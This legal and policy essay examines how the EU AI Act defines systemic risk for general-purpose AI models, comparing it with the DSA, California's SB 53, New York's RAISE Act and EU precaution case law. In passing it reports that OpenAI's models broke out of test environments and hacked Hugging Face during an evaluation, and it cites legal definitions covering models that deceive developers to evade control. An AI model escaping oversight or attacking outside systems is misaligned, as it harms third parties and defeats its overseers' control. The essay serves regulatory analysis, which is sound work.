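# Observed and forecast risks in the legal definition of systemic risk for general-purpose AI

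## What systemic risk means for general-purpose AI and who defines it

Systemic risk is a legal category in the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It covers large-scale harms that could come from the most capable general-purpose AI models. Companies that make such models have extra duties to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Some of these harms have already happened, while others have so far appeared only in laboratory tests, trends or expert judgement. Lawyers, companies and researchers disagree about which of them belong in the category.

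A general-purpose AI model, such as one that runs ChatGPT, can write software, translate a contract and answer a question about chemistry, and other companies can build it into their own products. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the EU AI Act's definitions, requires such a model to display "significant generality", perform many distinct tasks competently and fit into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". The model's provider is the company or body that develops it and places it on the market.

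### A late addition to the Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed an AI Act in April 2021 that sorted AI by use. The Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, still lists four levels of risk for AI systems: banned practices such as social scoring, high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications, and two lower levels with light duties or none. A general-purpose model does not fit naturally into these levels because, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, it has no single purpose to which a risk level could attach.

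That gap mattered little until OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had set its negotiating position on 6 December 2022. Under that position, model providers could have escaped regulation by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms of use, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the later political deal. The European Parliament moved more slowly, so it had time to react, and its position of June 2023 put duties on the models themselves.

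Negotiations then stalled. On 10 November 2023 Germany, France and Italy came out against the Parliament's approach, as Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* recounts, and the Council favoured codes of conduct instead. The compromise was a two-tier system, with basic duties for every general-purpose model and stricter rules for "high-impact" ones. Agence Europe reported that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. The final round of talks ran from 6 to 8 December 2023. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note on the compromise to the member states' ambassadors, lists the articles on general-purpose models as "new provisions". Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, traces some of the ambiguity of systemic risk to its hasty incorporation into the Act.

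### The definition, clause by clause

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a type of risk, and Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A harm that has already happened is therefore evidence of a risk, but the provider has to assess the chance of further harm.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Under Article 3(64), a capability is high-impact if it equals or goes beyond what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. Carey calls this definition recursive, because the most advanced models set the threshold, which rises whenever someone releases a better one.

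"Specific" is the hardest word in the clause. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three readings of it:

- The whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, must be peculiar to the most advanced models. Hardly anything would qualify, since older models pose risks in the same categories.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would qualify if a frontier model gives an attacker much more of it than an old model does.
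- The risk need only arise from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if they share them with many others. Discrimination and made-up facts could then qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule but concede that, under the prevailing test, a risk is systemic only if it is higher in the most advanced models. Commission guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as specific to those models, and the Act links those capabilities to benchmarks and training computation, a link that would make little sense for ordinary text or image generation. A risk that is equally high in old and new models is therefore not systemic, however high it is.

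A narrow reading of the next clause, "a significant impact on the Union market", would leave out harms to democracy or dignity that have no clear price. Hacker and colleagues argue for a broad reading because they see fundamental rights as part of how the EU constitutes its market. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, also doubts that the phrase narrows the definition much in practice.

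The impact can come from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harmful effects on people's health or safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The provisional text discussed in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* joined reach and effects with "and", but the final law uses "or due to". A model with few users may therefore still carry systemic risk if its harmful effects are reasonably foreseeable.

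Last, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies and products that build on a model. Because the wording is "can be", nobody has to show that the harm has already spread.

The Act covers harms that have not yet occurred, because its definition of systemic risk includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. People still disagree about how far ahead a provider must look, and on what evidence.

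Recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, guide its interpretation but create no duties by themselves. The European Commission's *Recital 110* gives examples of systemic risk that "include, but are not limited to" major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, effects on democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also lists dangers that "international approaches have so far identified", including weapons development, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of human control, harmful bias, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

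Soon after the political deal, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* classed self-replication as a hypothetical risk that nobody had yet observed. The legislators still included it in that list, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the category covers only harms that have already occurred. I would not put too much weight on this, because according to the recital, international bodies have seen a need "to pay attention" to such dangers, which is less than a finding that the harm is reasonably foreseeable.

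### Which risks count, and which models are covered

People often confuse two decisions: whether a risk, such as large-scale discrimination, is systemic, and whether a provider owes the extra duties for a particular model. For the second decision, the Act relies mainly on a presumption based on how much computation was used to train the model.

Article 3(65) makes the confusion easy because it ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues want the legislator to separate systemic risk from those capabilities. There are good reasons to place duties on only a few models, such as sparing small firms or saving enforcement staff, but none of them shows that other models are harmless. Their example is "nudification", the making of fake nude pictures of real people, which image models well behind the frontier can do. The harm is documented, but the systemic-risk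 tier probably does not cover it. In 2026 the legislators instead added AI systems that generate such material to the list of banned practices, with effect from December 2026, as the European Commission notes.

ESM3, an AI model for protein biology, shows the opposite mismatch, where the risk counts but the model may fall outside the definition. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that Recital 110 names biological risk, but that it is unclear whether a biological model is a general-purpose model.

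Because of the word "specific" in the definition, the systemic-risk tier can exclude an observed harm if older models cause it just as well. It can also include a harm nobody has seen if only the newest models make it likely. The quality of forecasts therefore matters more than it otherwise would.

### Four grades of evidence

The definition contains no scale for how well supported a risk must be. The following four terms supply one.

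An **observed harm** is one that has already happened and that someone can trace at least in part to an AI model. In one example, which Hacker and colleagues discuss, the chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent on the platform X.

A **demonstrated hazard** is a dangerous capability or behaviour that has appeared in tests or near misses but has not yet caused the harm in question. An incident's classification therefore depends on which harm is being considered. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was evaluating them (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The break-in itself was an observed harm, but it is a demonstrated hazard with respect to a larger harm, such as a lasting failure to stop an AI system.

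A **forecast risk** is a harm that has not yet been seen but whose likelihood people estimate from trends, models or expert judgement. One example is a biological attack by someone who could not have carried it out without an AI model's help. In an interview for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI warned regulators against ignoring biological risks merely because no visible "warning shot" has occurred.

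A **speculative risk** has no stated pathway, and no finding could count against it. For example, "Advanced AI will somehow dissolve society" is speculative if the person who asserts it cannot say how this would happen or what would change their mind.

Critics use "speculative" more widely. Carey calls the systemic risks of general-purpose models "speculative, diffuse" and contrasts them with financial systemic risk, where everyone can point to the crisis of 2008. The contrast was fair when he drew it in August 2025, but the Hugging Face intrusion has since weakened it for cyberattacks, though one break-in is far less serious than a financial crisis. Several of his examples, such as the erosion of democratic processes, become forecast risks (possibly weak ones) once someone specifies a pathway and a test.

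### Three aims in conflict

A rule on systemic risk has to serve three aims. Future-proofing means writing the rule so that it still fits after the technology changes. Legal certainty means that those bound by the rule can tell in advance what it requires. Administrative workability means that providers can comply, and a regulator can check that they do, with the staff, time and methods they have.

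Article 3(64) defines the threshold relative to the current frontier, so the definition never goes out of date. This also reduces legal certainty, because a provider cannot tell from the definition where the threshold will be next year. Hacker and colleagues note that a model could lose its systemic-risk status when rivals overtake it, even though its dangers and users stay the same.

A future-proof duty to look for any foreseeable large-scale harm will catch new dangers, but it also requires staff to check the results. Soares reports that the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising these models, had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team. Touzet advised concentrating on the few providers with the most capable models.

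Legal certainty and workability often go together, as with a fixed numerical threshold, but a rule can be workable and still leave providers uncertain. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers who follow the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, set their own levels of acceptable risk. This saves the AI Office from writing a threshold for every danger and every type of model, but a provider cannot be sure beforehand that the AI Office will accept its threshold.

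### Who decides

No single body defines systemic risk. The Parliament and the Council fixed the words, and everyone further down fills them in.

| Who | Which risks count | Which models are covered |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament and Council | Wrote Article 3(65) and Recital 110 | Wrote Article 3(64) and the first compute threshold |
| Commission, through the AI Office | Assesses the Code and checks providers' risk assessments | Designates models and can update the threshold |
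| Scientific panel of independent experts | Advises the AI Office | Can alert the Commission to a model |
| Drafters of the Code of Practice | Chose four risks that every signatory of the safety chapter must assess | No say |
| Providers | Look for further systemic risks in their own models | Notify the Commission, and may argue that a model poses no systemic risk |
| Courts | Settle what the definition means | Review the Commission's decisions |

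Under Article 3(47), references to the AI Office are legally references to the Commission. The Commission can adjust thresholds and benchmarks by itself, but changing the definition in Article 3(65) requires a new law.

Critics worry most about the role of providers. Carey objects that the companies whose models create the risks helped draft the Code and then run the assessments, and he expects them to favour risks that technical methods can measure. *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* (Karathanasis, 2025) raises the possibility that a provider will admit a risk is significant but deny that it is "systemic". Palumbo notes that the Commission limits this freedom by supervising providers' choices about which risks to mitigate. He also observes that "society as a whole" is so broad that a seemingly closed list of protected interests is in effect open. This leaves room for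 a provider to argue that a risk falls outside the definition and for the Commission to argue that it falls within it.

### The timetable

The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025, *AI Act implementation timeline*). The Code of Practice followed on 10 July 2025 and the Commission's guidelines for model providers on 18 July (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*). The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, so providers had the finished Code for just over three weeks beforehand. Under the compromise that the Council of the European Union described, models already on the market by then had until August 2027 to comply.

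For the first year, the European Commission could talk to providers but could not fine them, because its enforcement powers only began on 2 August 2026. The Commission lists these powers in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*: requests for information, access to models for evaluation, orders to reduce risks, withdrawal of a model from the market, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes its main effects as later deadlines for many high-risk systems, new bans and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that this role now includes sole supervision of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

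## Choosing the legal standard: actual, foreseeable or hypothetical harm

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers who mishandle systemic risk, so providers need to know which harms count as "actual or reasonably foreseeable". The legislators could have chosen a different standard, since other laws attach duties to harm that has already occurred, to any harm that someone could foresee, or only to foreseeable harm above a certain size. None of these laws mentions hypothetical harm, but opponents of open wordings fear that such wordings could cover it. EU courts had already addressed this concern in cases about antibiotics and pesticides.

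### The wordings a drafter can choose from

A drafter who wants as much certainty as possible can tie a duty to harm that has happened. California did this for incident reports in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known by its bill number, SB 53. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them involve actual harm:

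- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm

The other kind is a demonstrated hazard, in which a model deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

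A developer can usually find out whether someone has died, but not always whether the model contributed. A duty triggered by a death is acceptable for reporting, but it is a poor basis for prevention because it begins too late to prevent that death. For risk assessment, California chose wording that covers harm that has not yet happened.

The closest parallel to the AI Act's phrase is in Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services. It lists four groups of systemic risk, but the DSA does not define the term. The first group is the spread of illegal content. The other three are "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on fundamental rights; on public debate, elections and public security; and on matters such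 as public health, the protection of minors and gender-based violence.

The DSA lacks the AI Act's word "reasonably". Read literally, it therefore covers more risks, because people can foresee almost anything, and a court can't judge a platform by what a careful provider would have foreseen. In practice the difference is probably small. Article 34 also makes the assessment proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, so a platform need not examine a far-fetched danger in depth. A large platform also has years of data on what its users do, whereas the provider of a new model has to assess it before anyone outside has used it. The provider has to rely more on prediction, so "reasonably" matters more in the AI Act than it would in the DSA.

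California's wording for risk assessment is much narrower. Under SB 53 a "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

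- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves one of these three behaviours and the resulting incident could pass one of the two figures. A model that gives expert-level help with a weapon, for example, poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense if the resulting incident could pass neither figure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figure and the three behaviours as if any one of them were enough.

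The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a different concept, "critical harm". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) puts the threshold at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, and the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison adds that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The governor then negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces "critical harm" with California's definition of catastrophic risk, almost word for word, so many descriptions of the New York law still in circulation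 are out of date.

The figures set how large a harm must be but not how likely. Neither state defines "foreseeable" or "material", so a developer cannot tell from the statute whether a one-in-a-thousand chance counts. Nor can anyone predict whether a future attack would injure 49 people or 51. The main effect of the figures is to exclude whole kinds of harm. Discrimination, election manipulation and damage to mental health seldom arise from a single incident with a casualty count, and most of these harms are outside the three listed behaviours anyway. The AI Act or the DSA could cover all of them.

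### How EU courts limit precaution

The precautionary principle allows public authorities to act before scientists have established how large a risk is. The EU treaties mention the principle but do not define it, and its limits come from official guidance and court judgments.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets three conditions for applying the principle: potentially harmful effects have been identified, scientists have evaluated them as completely as the data allow, and the data are too thin, inconclusive or imprecise to determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Authorities may not then use missing proof of cause and effect, or a missing estimate of probability, as a reason to do nothing. They should consider even a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible. But they may never use the principle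 to justify an arbitrary decision, and their measures should not aim at zero risk.

The Pfizer case tested these limits. In December 1998 the Council withdrew permission to use four antibiotics as growth promoters in animal feed. It feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people, who needed the same drugs or related ones for treatment. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin. As Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle*, the company had a respectable case. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had pressed for action, and thought a full risk assessment impossible until someone had measured how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Danish doctors did not yet use virginiamycin's class of antibiotics to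 treat patients.

Pfizer lost its case in September 2002, when the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, held in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* that authorities may act without conclusive evidence and before harm occurs. The court reasoned that the precautionary principle is meant to prevent harm and would otherwise have no purpose. But authorities may not rely on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Before acting, they must have independent experts carry out as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. They may depart from the experts' conclusion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

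The Council could meet that standard. It had three studies on the link between virginiamycin in feed and resistance in humans, and Denmark had supplied new evidence from an experiment on live rats that resistance could transfer. The loss of a human medicine was a forecast risk, and the rat experiment supported the forecast by demonstrating a hazard.

In a companion case brought by the manufacturer Alpharma, the court went further, upholding the ban even though the Commission had not consulted the scientific committee about Alpharma's product. The committee's opinions on the other antibiotics, together with reports from national and international bodies, gave the institutions enough evidence. An AI regulator would often need to make the same kind of argument, since evaluators may know an older model far better than its successor.

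In *Gowan*, a 2010 case about the fungicide fenarimol, the European Court of Justice accepted weaker support for a restriction. The United Kingdom had assessed the substance for the EU and found the risk acceptable, and a working group of national experts had validated the assessment. At one point the Commission favoured a ten-year authorisation, but several member states worried that fenarimol might interfere with hormones, and the Commission eventually allowed it for 18 months and only on minor crops. The manufacturer, Gowan, objected that scientists had no established method of testing for such effects and that the Commission was in effect asking it to prove a complete absence of risk.

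The judges replied that the concerns were not "purely hypothetical". The Commission had cited several studies and reports on hormone disruption, and the OECD had not finished its guidelines for testing it. The judges thus treated unfinished test methods as a sign of scientific uncertainty, which supported precaution. The same argument would help the Commission in a dispute over an AI model, because methods for testing models are unfinished too. This is hard on companies, which cannot remove a doubt if the test needed to do so does not exist yet.

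The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* criticizes the judgment for giving the Commission "far too much discretion and far too little guidance". The criticism has some merit, because the judges looked only for manifest errors, and a handful of studies and a few unpersuaded governments were enough for the Commission to meet that standard. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* (Leonelli, 2021) describes the principle as an "inner limit" on the institutions' discretion, but that limit was loose in *Pfizer* and *Gowan*.

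A provider could invoke these judgments against a Commission order to reduce a risk. A biological danger that has appeared in tests of the model would almost certainly count as more than hypothetical, while a danger with no stated pathway would not. Neither judgment decides the intermediate case of a risk that rests on a trend alone, without experimental evidence. Both judgments also concern human health, and it is uncertain how far their reasoning extends to harms such as the erosion of democracy, for which there is rarely evidence comparable to a rat study.

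### Precaution in the Code of Practice

Recital (g) of the Code of Practice's safety chapter (number 7 in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*) recognises the "important role" of the precautionary principle, particularly where the lack or quality of scientific data prevents a complete assessment. Under the recital, signatories should therefore consider "the extrapolation of current adoption rates and research and development trajectories" when they identify systemic risks.

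A signatory must therefore consider more than what its current model does for its current users. Suppose each of a company's last three models gave better advice on laboratory work than the one before, and its user numbers double every year. The company should ask which harms become possible if both trends continue, even if no test of the current model has found anything alarming.

The Code's use of the precautionary principle is unusual in two ways. Signatories apply the principle to their own products, whereas in *Pfizer* and *Gowan* public authorities invoked it against companies. Recital (g) also treats precaution as the reason for extrapolating. In its 2000 communication, the European Commission treated extrapolation, for instance from animals to people, as a normal part of risk assessment, and precaution became relevant where scientists could not extrapolate because they had no model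 of the process.

The difference is less troubling than it looks, because recital (g) concerns only the identification of risks. The communication also places identification before scientific evaluation and requires less evidence for identification. A trend can be enough to make a provider investigate a risk without being enough to show that the risk is unacceptable. An opponent of speculative regulation could accept this, provided that a risk is dropped if closer examination does not support it.

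Recital (g) is also not a commitment. Its influence comes mostly through recital (i), under which signatories accept a "purposive interpretation" so that the chapter stays "effective, relevant, and future-proof". If they are unsure what the Code's appendix on risks means, they should read it in good faith in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. This helps future-proof the chapter but reduces legal certainty somewhat, because the AI Office may still conclude that a signatory has missed the purpose of a measure despite following its letter.

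### Must a regulator estimate how likely the harm is?

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the risk that trouble at one firm will spread to others and damage the whole economy. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a panel of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the FSOC can place a company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if "material financial distress" at the company "could" threaten the country's financial stability. Like the AI Act's phrase "can be propagated", this wording lets regulators act before a collapse happens.

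FSOC designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014, and MetLife sued. The case involved both the probability that MetLife would get into distress and the probability that its distress would then spread. FSOC assumed the distress and studied only what would follow.

In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Collyer (2016) rescinded FSOC's designation of MetLife. The judge found that FSOC had ignored or abandoned two of the definitions it had given the statute's key phrases in guidance years earlier. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reported that she called the process "fatally flawed" and the decision "arbitrary and capricious", partly because FSOC had not analysed how vulnerable MetLife was to distress. She also faulted FSOC for disregarding what the designation would cost the company. The law firm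 Dechert, in *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, interprets the ruling as barring designations that rest on a speculative scenario without strong supporting analysis.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) disagreed, arguing in its *Brief for Appellant* (2016) that the statute allows for the inherent uncertainty of financial crises and that FSOC's guidance had never promised an estimate of likelihood. In a supporting brief, the Constitutional Accountability Center (2017) defended FSOC for asking whether distress at MetLife could endanger the country rather than how likely that distress was.

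A regulator that must first show that a firm will probably fail is likely to act too late, because large failures are rare and hard to predict. That is a good reason to leave likelihood out of the legal test. But almost any big company looks dangerous if the regulator assumes a bad enough collapse, so a test that ignores likelihood cannot separate the companies that need supervision from those that are merely large.

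MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) gives less support to a general duty to estimate likelihood than is often assumed. Judge Collyer held FSOC to its own guidance and did not find that every law on systemic risk requires such an estimate. Hers was a trial court ruling, and no higher court decided the point because the government dropped its appeal in January 2018.

FSOC has since changed its guidance twice. In December 2019 it committed to assessing the likelihood of distress and weighing costs against benefits before any designation. In November 2023 it removed both requirements. Congress did not amend the relevant part of the statute between these changes, and a later council can change the guidance again.

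The AI Act leaves less room for this dispute. Article 3(2) makes probability part of the definition of risk, so neither a provider nor the Commission may assume a biological attack and assess only its consequences. They do not need a precise number, because the 2000 communication accepts that authorities may act without a quantified probability, and a reasoned range or an explained judgement might be enough. In *Pfizer* the court said that it would check measures against the institutions' published guidelines, so the Commission could face much the same challenge as FSOC if it departs from its own guidelines for providers without explanation.

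### One risk under five wordings

Suppose a person with little training might use a new model to make and release a dangerous pathogen. No such attack has happened, but tests suggest the model would give expert-level help. The table applies each legal wording to three versions of this risk, assuming each law covers the model. In the middle column, property damage stays far below $1 billion.

| Wording | Only the new model helps; thousands could die | Only the new model helps; at most 30 people could be hurt | Older models help just as much; thousands could die |
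|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that has occurred | Out | Out | Out |
| "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" (AI Act) | In | Doubtful | Probably out |
| "Actual or foreseeable" (DSA) | In | In | In |
| "Foreseeable and material", with figures (SB 53, amended RAISE Act) | In | Out | In |
| "Probable consequence" (RAISE Act before amendment) | Probably out | Out | Probably out |

The AI Act probably leaves out the risk in the last column because older models pose it just as much. California and New York also exclude help that is available elsewhere, but only if the information is publicly accessible "from a source other than a foundation model". The risk therefore still counts if old models are the only other source. Both states do exclude the risk from information that a public website provides in substantially similar form. The provider could then argue about whether the model merely repeated the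 website or gave expert-level assistance beyond it.

SB 53's casualty threshold also produces odd results. Five separate attacks with 20 victims each would harm 100 people but still fall outside the law, because no single incident harms more than 50. Under the AI Act, the five attacks might well count together, because its definition of systemic risk has no casualty threshold and covers risks that can spread at scale.

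The wordings also differ in how likely a harm must be. Suppose a provider estimates that releasing a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, or ten expected deaths a year. Nobody would call the attack a "probable consequence" of the release. It is certainly foreseeable, and a provider that had made this estimate could hardly deny that it was reasonably foreseeable. Whether the risk is "material" depends on whether materiality is judged by probability or by expected harm, since a 0.1% chance sounds immaterial but ten expected deaths a year do not. The two state laws contain far more numbers than the AI Act, but they do not settle which measure applies.

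Even wording that covers only harm that has occurred leaves its scope unclear. After a first anthrax attack, a drafter would have to decide whether a smallpox attack also counts as harm that has "occurred". If it does, the law already relies on forecasting by analogy; otherwise, the law would cover each pathogen only after that pathogen had caused a disaster.

### Whether case law and guidance can narrow an open term

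Defenders of open terms reply that they become clearer with use. The 2000 communication, for example, argues that the lack of a definition for the precautionary principle need not cause legal uncertainty, because official practice and court review clarify the principle over time.

In *Gowan*, the European Court of Justice repeated that rules must be clear and precise, so that people can know their rights and obligations and act accordingly. Gowan argued that the pesticide directive failed this test because it contained no criteria for effects on hormones. The Court disagreed because such effects "unequivocally" belonged among harmful effects on health, and the directive did not need a separate test for each of them. By the same reasoning, AI help with a biological attack plainly concerns public health, so the lack of a test method is unlikely to make the AI Act's wording too unclear. A provider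 would have a better argument where the alleged harm is to "society as a whole".

But a phrase can be clear enough to be valid and still leave a company unsure what to do. Courts are also slow to clarify it. The judgment on Pfizer's additive came almost four years after the Council banned it in December 1998, and Gowan waited about four years for a judgment after the 2006 directive. At that pace, a judgment on a Commission decision from August 2026 would arrive in 2030, several generations of models later. In both cases, the courts told the institutions which steps to follow but accepted a broad reading of the risk, so the judgments did little to narrow it.

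Guidance works faster, and the Commission can adjust it as evidence comes in. It is also easier to reverse, as FSOC has shown, so companies may plan around an interpretation that later officials drop. Figures in a statute are more stable but harder to update. California requires a yearly review of some of its definitions, but "catastrophic risk" is not among them, so the figure of 50 people will stay until the legislature changes it.

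It is probably better for the law to use an open phrase such as "reasonably foreseeable" and leave the detail to published guidance, which officials may change only if they give reasons. The phrase can then cover a danger that nobody had thought of in 2024, and a provider can still look up what evidence the AI Office expects this year. Fixed figures suit incident reports, where someone can count the injured, but they are a weak guide to the risk of an attack that has not happened.

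## Weighing evidence from incidents and experiments

Guidance on what is "reasonably foreseeable" will help providers only if they and the AI Office grade evidence the same way. Most of that evidence comes from incidents and experiments. Incidents happen outside the laboratory, but it is seldom clear how much an AI model contributed to them. Experiments can measure that contribution, but usually under conditions unlike those of a real attack or election. In July 2026, an experiment became an incident when OpenAI's test of its models' hacking skills led to a real break-in at Hugging Face.

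### A procedure for grading a risk

A regulator, or a provider preparing its own risk assessment, can place a candidate risk on the four-grade scale in five steps:

1. State the pathway to harm: who does what with the model, who suffers, and how badly. Name the decisive step, which is the point where the model's contribution changes the outcome. If nobody can do this, the risk is speculative and the procedure stops.
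2. Collect incidents and near misses, and note how strong the evidence is that a model contributed to each.
3. Collect test results, including those that found no effect.
4. Ask how far each result carries over to the world. Compare the people, tools, safeguards and defences in the test with real ones, and check whether the tested model is still current.
5. Choose the grade. Actual harm that someone can trace even partly to a model is an observed harm. If only the decisive step has occurred, in a near miss or a realistic test, the risk is a demonstrated hazard. If the case rests on trends, expert judgement or tests of something easier than the decisive step, it is a forecast risk.

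Identifying the decisive step in a risk scenario keeps people from reading too much into a test. In the usual scenario for a biological attack, that step is an untrained person succeeding at laboratory work they could not otherwise have done. A model's ability to answer written questions about virology does not show that it can make this possible.

A grade describes the kind of evidence behind a risk, not how likely or severe the harm is. A minor harm may have been observed while one that could kill thousands is only forecast. The same risk can also have one grade for a small version of the harm and another for a large version. The grade also does not show whether a risk is "specific" to the most advanced models, as the AI Act requires. Showing that requires a comparison with older models, which few incident reports or experiments include.

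### What incident records leave out

Near misses rarely reach a public record. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, weeks before the models reached Hugging Face. A regulator counting incidents in June 2026 would have counted none of these. This gap is serious because small failures happen more often than disasters and could give warning of them.

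The law can also leave incidents out of the record. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, developers would have to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage. As *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, the duty would apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). The Hugging Face intrusion began inside a structured test, so a developer could argue that it doesn't have to report a similar intrusion.

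The incidents that become public are a skewed sample. Switzerland has confirmed its first five cyberattacks using AI agents, and four of them succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The true success rate of such attacks may be lower than 80%, because a failed attack can go unnoticed, and even a victim who notices it has little reason to find out whether the attacker used AI.

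It is also often unclear which model caused an incident. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI named its own models five days later. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to realise that its models were responsible. A company with only its own server logs will seldom be able to identify the model an attacker used.

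Even when an incident is correctly attributed to AI, the harm might have happened without it. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has warned of AI-assisted attacks that trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms. Criminals were causing such payments long before they had AI, so to work out what AI added, an investigator would have to know what the same criminals could have done without it.

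Incident records are weakest as evidence about rare, severe events. Suppose AI-enabled biological attacks happen at random, on average once every ten years. The chance of seeing none in three years is then e^−0.3, or about 74%. If they happen once every hundred years, the chance is about 97%. Three years without an attack therefore favour the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 57%. Even that overstates the evidence for a low rate today, because the models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2023 and have been in use for only months.

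### What experiments can and cannot show

A human uplift trial measures whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the model or only the internet, give everyone a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and compare the results. Random assignment provides a comparison that incident reports lack. But the stand-in may be easier or harder than the real task, and volunteers differ from attackers in motivation and available time. If few people succeed in either group, a trial also needs many volunteers to detect a difference.

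The choice of control group matters for the AI Act. Comparing people who use a new model with people who use only the internet shows how much the model helps in total. To find out whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models, researchers would also need a group that uses an older or weaker model.

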